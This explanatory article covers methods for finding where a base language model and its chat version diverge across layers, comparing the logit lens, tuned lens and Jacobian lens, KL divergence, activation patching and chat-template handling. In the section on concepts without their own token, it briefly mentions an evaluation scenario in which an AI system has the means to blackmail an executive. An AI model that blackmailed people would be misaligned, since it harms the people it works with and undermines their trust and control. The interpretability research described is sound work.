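# Where base and chat language models diverge across their layers: comparisons with the logit lens, tuned lens and activations

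## Base models, chat models and predictions read before the last layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train a *base model*, which continues text, and then train it further to produce a *chat model*, which follows instructions and answers questions. Both models have the same arrangement of layers, so researchers can run them on the same text and compare their internal states at each layer to find where the further training makes a difference.

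The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a teaching tool for non-experts, mentions that one version of the Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each model has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary, and outputs a probability for each one. To write a reply, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

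### From base model to chat model

In *pretraining*, a developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Hugging Face's course lesson *Chat Templates* illustrates the result with a small model, SmolLM3. Given "The weather today is", the base version might continue with "sunny and warm". The chat version responds to the question "What's the weather like?" with an answer.

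The company's technical guide, also called *Chat templates*, stresses that a chat model, like a base model, only continues a sequence of tokens. Software first uses a *chat template* to convert the conversation into one sequence, with *control tokens* that mark where each turn begins and who is speaking. If the sequence lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the chat model may continue the user's message. Even chat models with the same base can use different markers, as the guide shows with two built on Mistral-7B.

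*Post-training* covers all the training after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually open example. The team built its base model by pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then adding two shorter stages of at most 100 billion tokens each. From the base model they made Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, and then preference optimization, in which it learns to favor the better of two candidate answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that scored well, often on an automatic check. For the larger Think model, base training took about 47 days on the team's cluster. Post-training took about nine days, and much of that time went to repeated trial runs and evaluation.

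Base training and post-training are not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the middle stage of base training to prepare the model for later training. Such a base model has already been trained on questions and answers, so comparing it with its chat model shows only what post-training added, not everything the network learned about conversation.

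Researchers can compare base and chat models layer by layer because post-training changes the values of the weights but, in ordinary releases, doesn't add or remove layers. Layer 20 of the chat model started as an exact copy of layer 20 of the base model, so researchers know which layers correspond. One thing they want to learn is whether the two layers still do the same job. The vocabulary usually matches too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a single vocabulary of 262,000 entries for both versions, with some control tokens reserved for chat formatting. However, the base models produce a general end token and the chat models an end-of-turn marker, so their predictions at the end of a reply differ by design.

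The method also needs the weights of both the base and chat models, and developers do not always publish the base. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no released base model. They published all the intermediate checkpoints of their own models.

### How a prediction builds up through the layers

At every token position the network maintains a vector, a list of numbers that runs from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the *residual stream*. It begins as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token at that position. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes an update and adds the update on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

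h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the residual stream at layer l and F_l(h_l) is that layer's update. Repeat the step and the state at any depth turns out to be a running sum: the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it. A late layer can therefore act on something the second layer added. They also observe that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole vector space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. There is thus no reason to expect two separately pretrained models to store the same information in the same direction. A chat model inherits its directions from its base model, so comparing their vectors directly has some meaning, though post-training may have shifted those directions.

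Each position in the text has its own residual stream. *Attention*, a component of the layers, carries information from the streams of earlier positions to those of later ones. The internal states form a grid, with the text along one side and the layers along the other. Researchers call a difference "late" when it appears in layers close to the output, wherever it falls in the text.

Three operations follow the last layer. *Final normalization* rescales the vector to a standard size. The *unembedding*, a matrix written W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the vector into one score per token, called a *logit*. *Softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. In a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. Logits of 12.2 and 10 give the same probabilities,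 because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### The logit lens

Nothing in the arithmetic confines those three operations to the end of the network. The vector at layer 10 has the same length as the final one, so the same normalization and the same matrix apply to it. Doing this gives the *logit lens*:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here p_l is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, with one for each layer at each position. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid something can backfire, uses this formula and checks that it reproduces the model's output exactly at the last layer.

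The lens leaves out every update that the remaining layers would add to the running sum. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the reading as the model's prediction if nothing more enters the stream. At every layer but the last, the remaining layers do add more, so a reading can contain predictions that never reach the output. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy students, one participant gave a Llama model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

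The technique goes back to a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*, about OpenAI's GPT-2. The version in the examples had 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Readings from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. In most cases the model's uncertainty had dropped sharply by the middle layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later readings gave the correct "autoregressive". Other predictions needed nearly all the layers. When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped before the last word, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, although the model could have copied it from the preceding sentence.

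nostalgebraist offered two reasons why intermediate vectors should make sense under a matrix that the model applies only at the end. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates stable from one layer to the next, and a common training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees this, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same outputs, yet produce gibberish under the lens. nostalgebraist also warned in the post that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

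Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on several later model families and proposed the *tuned lens*, which adds a learned correction for each layer. The newer *Jacobian lens* instead maps a layer's state to the last layer using that state's average effect on the last layer's state.

### Measuring the distance between two predictions

To compare the base and chat models at one layer is to compare two probability distributions. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions P and Q it is

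KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all tokens, of P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to tokens that P makes likely. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Suppose the base model gives "yes" and "no" 0.5 each, and the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(base ‖ chat) is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. KL(chat ‖ base) is 0.37 nats, so a published figure is hard to interpret without the order.

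The KL divergence between the two models can be large even when both prefer the same token. Suppose the first model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and one other token 0.4. If the second model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the preferred token changes, but the divergence is only 0.08 nats. If the second model instead gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both models prefer "yes", but the divergence is 0.31 nats.

We can compare base and chat models by running both on the same tokens, decoding p_l from each at every layer, and finding the depth at which their predictions diverge. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) asks a related question within a single model, which is how far each layer's prediction is from the model's final one.

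### Three things that "diverge late" can mean

The claim that a base model and its chat model diverge late could mean that their decoded predictions differ only in the late layers, or that their activations, the residual-stream vectors, differ only there. It could also mean that post-training changed the late layers' weights and that this change causes the difference. The first reading is easily mistaken for the third but does not imply it.

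A toy example with a two-number residual stream shows how two models' predictions can diverge many layers after their activations do. The first number is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the unembedding ignores the second number, and there is no normalization. Both models start at (0, 0). Post-training has changed layer 5 of the chat model so that it adds 2.2 to the second number, which moves the chat model to (0, 2.2) while the base model stays at (0, 0). The logit lens still gives even odds for both, so their KL divergence is zero. Both states then stay the same until layer 25, which has identical weights in the two models and adds the second number to the first. The base model remains at (0, 0), but the chat model moves to (2.2, 2.2), which decodes to probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The predictions therefore first diverge at layer 25, by 0.51 nats, although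 the activations diverged at layer 5, where the weights were changed. Without layer 25, that difference would never have reached the output.

Real models have plenty of room for differences that a lens doesn't show. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, leaving the rest available for information that other layers use. A difference can also be at another position in the text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the answer comes from the state at the last position. That state draws on earlier positions through attention, so a lens at the last position can't show a difference at an earlier one until some layer has carried it forward.

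Two models' activations can differ from the first layers onward in ways that no later layer uses, so an early difference does not necessarily affect the output.

The same problem arises when comparing two kinds of outcome within one model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks the probability of an unwanted word through 28 layers, with and without an instruction against it. Among the prompts with the strongest pull toward the word, the instruction cut its final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when it succeeded and from 0.94 to 0.86 when it failed. Successes and failures separated only in the last layers. The paper takes this as a hint that the instruction takes effect, or fails to, in layers 22 to 27, but needs a further analysis to find the components responsible.

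Finding out what causes a model's output requires changing something in the model. Lincroft and colleagues contrast the logit lens, which observes a state, with *activation patching*, which replaces a state and measures the effect on the output. In their example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If inserting a state from its run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to Paris, that state was sufficient to change the answer in this context. Researchers can also move states between a base model and its chat model, or join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other, which Laubrock calls *model stitching*. Swapping weights and swapping states can give different results. In the two-number example, post-training did not change layer 25, so exchanging that layer's weights would do nothing, but putting the base model's state into the chat model just after layer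 25 would remove the whole difference. Zhou, who exchanges parts of layers between the two models, cautions that a strong effect from the late layers does not make the earlier ones irrelevant, since late computation can still depend on their output.

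## Choosing a lens, and how each lens can mislead

The same two models can look alike at layer 10 under one lens and different under another, because the logit lens skips the later layers, while the tuned and Jacobian lenses approximate them in different ways. A researcher comparing a base model with its chat model must also decide whether to use the same lens for both.

### Early layers under the logit lens

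The logit lens needs no training, but it treats an intermediate vector as if it were a final one. Belrose and colleagues found that this biases its predictions toward some tokens. At each layer, they averaged the lens's predictions over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. An unbiased lens could be wrong at individual positions, but its average would match the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits.

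In more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the lens's top token was often the input token. If the lens returns the input token for both models in a paired comparison, they will appear to agree perfectly, whatever else their states contain.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the trouble partly to drift, a change in how the network represents things at different depths. A few coordinates with very large values add to the problem. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the residual stream's statistics from then on. Because of the final normalization, one huge coordinate shrinks the influence of all the others on the lens's output.

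A small divergence between two unreadable early predictions doesn't show that the models still agree. Suppose that at some early layer the lens gives 0.98 of the probability to the same junk token in both models. The base model's reading splits the remaining 0.02 evenly between "yes" and "no", while the chat model's splits it nine to one. KL(base ‖ chat) is then only 0.01 nats, but it would be 0.51 nats if the junk token were removed and the other probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The lens can also exaggerate a difference. If post-training happens to shift the junk token's score, the measured divergence will be large, even though it may never affect the output.

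More recent models have the same problem in a milder form. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by favoring tokens whose logit-lens probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last. The results were inconsistent across ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, DoLa raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 26 to 32 percent but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44 to 39 percent. Correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer, so the early layers gave DoLa almost nothing to contrast.

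The same pattern can distort a comparison of base and chat models. If the lens gives the tokens of interest almost no probability in either model before layer 20, it can hardly show a difference in those probabilities until then. The measured divergence depth may then reflect little more than the depth at which the lens starts to work.

### A learned correction, and what it learns

The tuned lens inserts an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, before the usual last steps:

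p_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The vector b_l stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, a quantity that the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a *translator*. They leave the model itself unchanged and choose A_l and b_l to minimize

the average over text of KL(p_final ‖ p_l)

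where p_final is the model's own final prediction. The target is that prediction, not the token that came next in the text, so training doesn't reward a translator for knowing things the model doesn't know. Each translator starts as the identity, which makes it a plain logit lens, and then trains for 250 steps on about 262,000 tokens each. A full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

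Belrose and colleagues judged the result by *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain predictions are about the text that follows. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth they plotted, and its results varied less from model to model. They also found gains and much less bias on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM. They plot the improvement layer by layer and don't summarize it in a single number.

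The training objective also explains how this lens misleads. A translator gets a low loss by matching the model's final prediction, even if the model hasn't computed that prediction yet. If certain hidden states usually lead to a certain token, the translator can learn the association and output the token many layers early.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a case of the tuned lens being misleading in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model's layers onward, while the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both showed "Mars" first and "red" afterward.

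Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. All of its advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant vector b_l, which gave it a better default guess but was the same whatever the input text.

Belrose and colleagues found evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions the model also uses. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens, erased them one at a time, and measured the effect on the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They saw no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) nonetheless class both the logit lens and the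 tuned lens as correlational, because the model may not use the information that a lens decodes from its state.

These positions are compatible. In the Mars example, the direction for "Mars" surely influences the final "red", so erasing it should affect both the lens and the model. The tuned lens can rely on the right directions and still show the wrong stage of the computation, which is the error that matters for a question about depth.

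### An average derivative in place of a prediction

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also uses one matrix per layer, but no training objective shapes it. A *Jacobian* is a table of derivatives. Here each entry records how much one number in the final state changes when one number in the state at layer l changes slightly. The lens averages these tables:

J_l = the average, over prompts and positions t and t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

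p_l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Setting J_l to the identity gives back the logit lens. The average covers the current position and all later ones, so the reading includes tokens the model may produce later as well as the next one. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, though a lens computed from ten prompts already beat the other two lenses on their tests.

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ, for example, when a number in the residual stream always rises along with the eventual answer but no later layer uses it. A tuned lens can predict the answer from that number. The Jacobian lens leaves it out because the derivative of the output with respect to it is zero.

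Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted token. They measured how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the multi-step factual questions, and large on the other four, which included arithmetic and translation. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a period or a line break. On the multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the corresponding directions of either other lens.

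For next-token prediction, the order was reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they built the lens to show what a model is working with, not what it will output next. But it limits what we can conclude from comparing two models. If their Jacobian readings diverge, the models are disposed to output different tokens at some point, but their next-token predictions may not differ.

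Attempts to repeat the work outside Anthropic have had mixed results. One test compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's top next token at all 11 layers examined in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. This fits the Jacobian lens's poor next-token score on Claude. The Jacobian lens also did worse on each of the five tokens after that, which is harder to explain because later tokens ought to be its strength. However, the test did not look for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens has always worked unusually well on GPT-2 models. The result is still a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in every model, especially small ones.

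A separate group used an advance draft of the paper to reproduce several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger model. They computed the lens from only 25 prompts. The method therefore works on at least one model from another developer.

### A base model and its chat model under the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a production Claude model with the base model it came from. In one example, a user mentions having taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and adds that the pain is gone. The researchers read both models at layer 58, on the word "is" in the user's sentence, before any request or reply. The chat model's top tokens included "safe" and "safely" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" in both cases.

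Similar differences appeared in sets of seven to ten prompts in which users mentioned a bereavement, described a hazard without noticing it, or asked the model to think of something and keep it to itself. The base and chat models gave similar replies, and the relevant concepts ranked high in both during the reply. In the chat model, these concepts tended to rank high earlier, while it was processing the user's message.

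The models can differ in this way even when their outputs match exactly. Gurnee and colleagues told both models not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. Both copied it perfectly, and the forbidden concept appeared in the readings of both. But words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93 percent of the chat model's trials and 17 percent of the base model's. For "damn", the figures were 82 and 30 percent. The researchers tentatively suggest that the chat model registers its own failure, but concede that the instruction itself might bring up these words.

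These results suggest that base and chat models diverge before the final layers. The Tylenol reading comes from the middle of the network, at a position before either model has begun to answer. But the results don't establish where the difference starts, because the counts for the forbidden concepts pool all layers from 38 to 92 and the other sets of prompts are small.

### One lens for both models, or one each

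Gurnee and colleagues write that they applied the lens "identically to both" models, which could mean that they used one matrix for both or computed a separate one for each in the same way. This matters because every reading depends on both a state and a readout, and post-training can change either.

Giving each model its own lens makes each curve end at that model's true output. But if post-training changed the unembedding or the final normalization, identical states in the two models will decode to different predictions, and the measured divergence will combine changes in the states with changes in the readout.

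Separately trained tuned lenses add a further problem, because each is trained to match its own model's final outputs. Suppose the two models' states are identical at an early layer, and the translator there contributes little more than a default guess, as in the early layers of Claude. If the base model's final predictions average 0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", and the chat model's average 0.9 and 0.1, the two lenses will show a divergence of 0.51 nats at that layer. This divergence comes entirely from the final outputs that the lenses were trained to match.

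Reading both models through the base model's complete lens removes this problem, since any divergence must then come from the states. However, decoding the chat model's last state with the base model's unembedding gives a prediction that neither model makes, so the final point on the curve no longer measures the difference between the two models' outputs.

One compromise is to use the base model's translators with the chat model's own unembedding. The curve again ends at the chat model's real output, and the translators contain nothing learned from the chat model. A change in the unembedding can still affect the lens's predictions at every layer, so some experiments that move states between models swap the readout as a separate step.

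Belrose and colleagues tested this compromise on LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They trained one tuned lens on each model, using general text from the RedPajama dataset, and compared how closely the two lenses matched Vicuna's final predictions. On RedPajama text, the lens copied from LLaMA did worse than Vicuna's own lens by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On conversations from Anthropic's Helpful Harmless data, they found no significant difference. The copied lens also did far better than the logit lens. They conclude that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the tuned lens uses.

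An English token is often about four bytes long, so the worst-case penalty of 0.3 bits per byte comes to about 1.2 bits, or 0.8 nats, per token. If two models' predictions at the same layer differ by less than that, the lens could account for the whole difference. The tie on conversations is more reassuring, but neither lens was trained on conversations, so both may have been equally inaccurate there.

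The test supports only the claim that a linear map trained to decode the base model's layers also decodes the chat model's layers, about as well as a map trained on the chat model itself. It does not show that the two models' states are equal, because Belrose and colleagues compared Vicuna's readings with Vicuna's own output and never with LLaMA's readings. An average over many tokens could also hide large changes at a few of them, such as the first words of a refusal. Vicuna is also a 2023 model made by fine-tuning on instructions, and base translators may not fit current chat models, which receive longer post-training, so the fit is worth checking for each pair.

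A copied lens can also miss a divergence in the early layers, as in the earlier two-number example. There, layer 5 of the chat model changes the second number, but this has no effect on the logit lens until layer 25, which is identical in both models, adds the second number to the first. The second number is always zero in the base model, so a translator trained on that model learns nothing about how to treat it and leaves it alone. The copied lens therefore shows no divergence until layer 25. Suppose instead that the translator is trained on the chat model, and that layer 5 writes 2.2 on some prompts and zero on others. The translator would then learn to add the second number to the first, and the divergence would appear at layer 5. A Jacobian lens computed on the base model would also show the divergence at layer 5, because the derivative depends on what layer 25 would do with the second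 number, even if that number is always zero in the base model.

The copied tuned lens is weakest on directions that only the chat model uses, which are often the ones a comparison is meant to find. The Vicuna result suggests that these directions mattered little to that model's average prediction, but it doesn't show how much they matter to particular behaviors.

### Concepts with no token of their own

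All three lenses rank the tokens in the vocabulary, so a concept can appear under its own name only if that name is a single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If a lens shows only "photo", a reader can't tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism or another word that begins the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a test scenario where an AI system has the means to blackmail an executive. "Blackmail" is not a single token in Claude's vocabulary, and the lens returned "black" and "ext", the opening pieces of longer words. A base model and its chat model usually lack single tokens for the same words. If the base model's state represented the color black and the chat model's represented blackmail, "black" could be the top token in both readings, and the models would wrongly appear to agree.

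The Qwen replication shows that what a lens can reveal depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, the Jacobian lens often returned tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence". Weakening those directions made the model worse at working out the context, though that evidence is preliminary. A model with a mostly English vocabulary might represent the same idea but have no single token for it that the lens could return.

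Gurnee and colleagues tried two remedies. Their *template lens* covers about 12,700 common words, including those that take several tokens. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the model's states at that point, and derived a direction that separates this word's contexts from the others'. The template lens returned "blackmail" directly. On 126 questions with hidden intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, it did about equally well at every length, whereas the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the concepts got longer. But someone has to choose the word list in advance, and the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. An *oracle lens* produces whole phrases, such as "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" for the Tylenol overdose, but it requires training two additional models.

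Even with a better word list, a lens misses much of a state. Gurnee and colleagues took the vectors for various concepts in Claude and split each into a part that 16 Jacobian-lens directions could express and a remainder. The expressible part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. But when the model had to name something, swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5 percent. The part the lens misses may therefore matter little to what a model can put into words on request, but it could still hold differences in grammar, formatting or other habits that no single word describes.

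### Matching the lens to the question

The tuned lens is the best starting point for finding the layer where two models' next-token predictions diverge, using the base model's translators for both models and each model's own unembedding. Training a second set of translators on the chat model is also worthwhile. If a divergence appears earlier with the second set, the cause could be the translators or a direction that only the chat model uses. Passing the base model's states through both sets helps to separate these causes, because the states are identical and any remaining divergence must come from the lenses.

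The logit lens is good enough for a first look and for the last few layers, where all three lenses gave nearly the same readings on Claude. Anyone using it on earlier layers should also plot how far each layer's reading is from the same model's final prediction. Where that distance is large in both models, a small divergence between them is very weak evidence that they are similar at that layer.

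The Jacobian lens suits questions about what a model represents internally but does not output, such as whether a chat model has already assessed a danger while processing the user's message. It is unsuitable for finding the layer at which a next-token prediction forms. Before using it on a small model, or one on which nobody has tried it, researchers should check that it recovers some intermediate concepts they already know must be there.

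None of the three lenses is much use for the earliest layers. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, no two lenses agreed, and Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that none of them gave meaningful readings there. A researcher who wants to know whether post-training changed those layers has to compare the activation vectors directly.

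## Running both models on the same text and measuring where they part

Once researchers have a lens, they pick a base model and its chat model, choose prompts, feed both models the same tokens, decide how to handle the chat template, decode every layer and average the results, in that order. Most of the possible mistakes come before decoding, and they create differences between the models that post-training did not cause.

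### Picking the pair

The chat model must descend from the exact base model it is compared with, which can be hard to establish. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) could use only 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models in *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, because some models' pages on Hugging Face do not name the base. The files behind a model's name can also change, so Zhou (2026), who also studied such pairs in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, recorded the exact revision of each checkpoint.

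A model released as a base may already behave like a chat model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 math questions without a template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers call it a nearly pure base model. They suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions joined to their answers, which would limit a base-chat comparison just as the instruction data in Olmo 3's base training does. The test takes little compute and is worth running on any base model before comparing it with a chat model.

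The two models must also split text into the same tokens and number them the same way, or their lists of probabilities won't line up. Zhou's second study drops any position where the tokenizers disagree. It also masks rows of the unembedding matrix that don't correspond to real tokens. Developers often add these rows as padding to suit the hardware, and without a mask, softmax gives them some of the probability. If the chat model has a few extra tokens, the simplest fix is to keep only the tokens both models share and rescale each distribution to sum to one.

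### Choosing prompts

Kishino and colleagues treated each layer of a model as a separate model. They caution that their KL divergences depend on the texts they used, which were 10,000 passages from a large pretraining dataset. Ordinary web text is a fair test of general next-token prediction, but it contains few of the situations in which chat training is meant to change a model's behavior.

Zhou built a set of 1,400 prompts for one experiment: 300 factual questions, 200 reasoning problems, 250 prompts with formatting instructions, 300 ordinary conversations, 150 safety prompts, 100 prompts about style and 100 easy prompts. Any average over this set depends on those proportions. If the models diverge at earlier layers on formatting prompts than on factual ones, adding formatting prompts will make the average depth of divergence shallower even though the models are the same, so a study should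 report results for each category as well as the total.

The wording of the prompts has to match too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version on prompts without pronouns. The main experiments on the chat model had used different wording, so the researchers reran that model on the pronoun-free prompts. Otherwise, a difference in phrasing could have been mistaken for an effect of post-training.

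### One history for both models

If each model writes its own reply, the replies soon differ, and from then on the models are processing different texts. Comparing their layers after that point can't show how much of a difference comes from the weights and how much from the text. Even two identical copies of one model would show different predictions at every layer if one had written "Sure, here is" and the other "I don't know".

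Free generation also changes which positions enter the average. In the convergence-gap study, the main curves for Mistral 7B average over 1.38 million token positions for the base model and 0.50 million for the chat model. The two averages therefore can't cover the same positions, although Zhou describes all the study's comparisons as using matched histories. Base models often keep generating after a chat model would have stopped, and the extra text may be repetitive and easy to predict.

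The remedy is to fix one sequence in advance and feed it to both models, whatever either would have written. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. At each position the model makes its prediction, but the next token comes from the fixed sequence. Both models then have a *shared history*, an identical sequence of preceding tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used this design to compare final predictions. They gave the chat model a question q and recorded its reply o, always taking the most probable token. Then, for each position t in the reply, they compared

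P_base(next token | q, o_1, …, o_{t−1}) with P_chat(next token | q, o_1, …, o_{t−1})

Zhou did much the same in a follow-up to the main curves, taking one reply the chat model had written for each prompt, replaying it through both models and reading every layer. It is best to replay the token IDs directly, because converting the reply to text and tokenizing it again may produce different tokens.

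Using a reply written by one of the two models favors that model in the comparison. If the chat model wrote the reply by always taking its top token, every token is that model's top prediction, while the reply may start with a polite opening that the base model would rarely produce. Zhou also ran the reverse test, with replies written by the base model. Text that neither model wrote treats the two more evenly, though it may contain none of the behavior of interest. Some chat models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 chat models, can also write out their reasoning before they answer. With that mode on, reasoning could make up most of the shared history, and the average would then mostly describe reasoning rather than answers.

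Giving both models the same preceding tokens does not make their internal states at those positions equal, and attention can carry the differences forward to later positions. These are real differences between the models, so there is no reason to remove them.

### With or without the chat template

If the chat model gets its usual template and the base model gets plain text, the extra template tokens may cause some of the measured difference between them. If neither gets the template, the inputs match, but the chat model is no longer getting its usual format. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first Gemma models, warns that unformatted input is "out-of-distribution for the model" and will very likely lead to worse replies.

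Giving the chat template to both models often fails, because the base model may never have learned the control tokens. In the models that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the embeddings of the chat tokens stay at their random initial values until a middle stage of training, so a checkpoint from before that stage has learned nothing about them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts produced gibberish from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the researchers used plain prompts for the base model and formatted ones for the chat model. On introspective questions, "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34 percent in the chat model and under 9 percent in the base model, but the researchers acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template.

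A template in ordinary words can also change how a model behaves. Liu and colleagues tested one that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. It made the Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer questions. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged zero on five math tests with this template, compared with 38 percent with no template and 26 percent with Qwen's own chat template.

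*LLM DNA* (2025) concludes that leaving out the chat template is the fairer way to compare chat and base models. The method computes a fingerprint from each model's responses and uses it to predict which models are related. These predictions were 1 to 3 percent more accurate without the templates. Leaving them out is probably fairer for tracing ancestry. But a chat model may look more like its base without the template because some of what it learned in post-training is no longer active, and a study of post-training should include those effects.

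*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) used plain prompts for the main experiments and the chat template as a check. The chat models agreed with a reference ordering better than their base models did at every size, with or without the template, but two of the chat models had much larger margins with it. Plain prompts may be enough to establish the direction of a difference, but an exact figure needs to be reported along with the template used.

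The best available answer to the dilemma is to run three conditions on the same reply: the base model with plain text, the chat model with plain text, and the chat model with its template. Zhou did this for the convergence gap. Because the gap is a single number for each position, the total difference splits exactly into two parts:

(chat with template − base) = (chat without − base) + (chat with template − chat without)

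The first part compares the two models on identical input. The second shows how the template changes the chat model. In Zhou's data, each made up roughly half the total. The split lacks a fourth condition, the base model with the template, which would show how much the extra tokens affect any model. That condition is worth running if the base model has learned the control tokens.

The template also shifts every position in the chat model's input. The third token of the reply might be 20th in one sequence and 35th in the other, so software should align the sequences at the start of the reply.

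### Decoding and storing the layers

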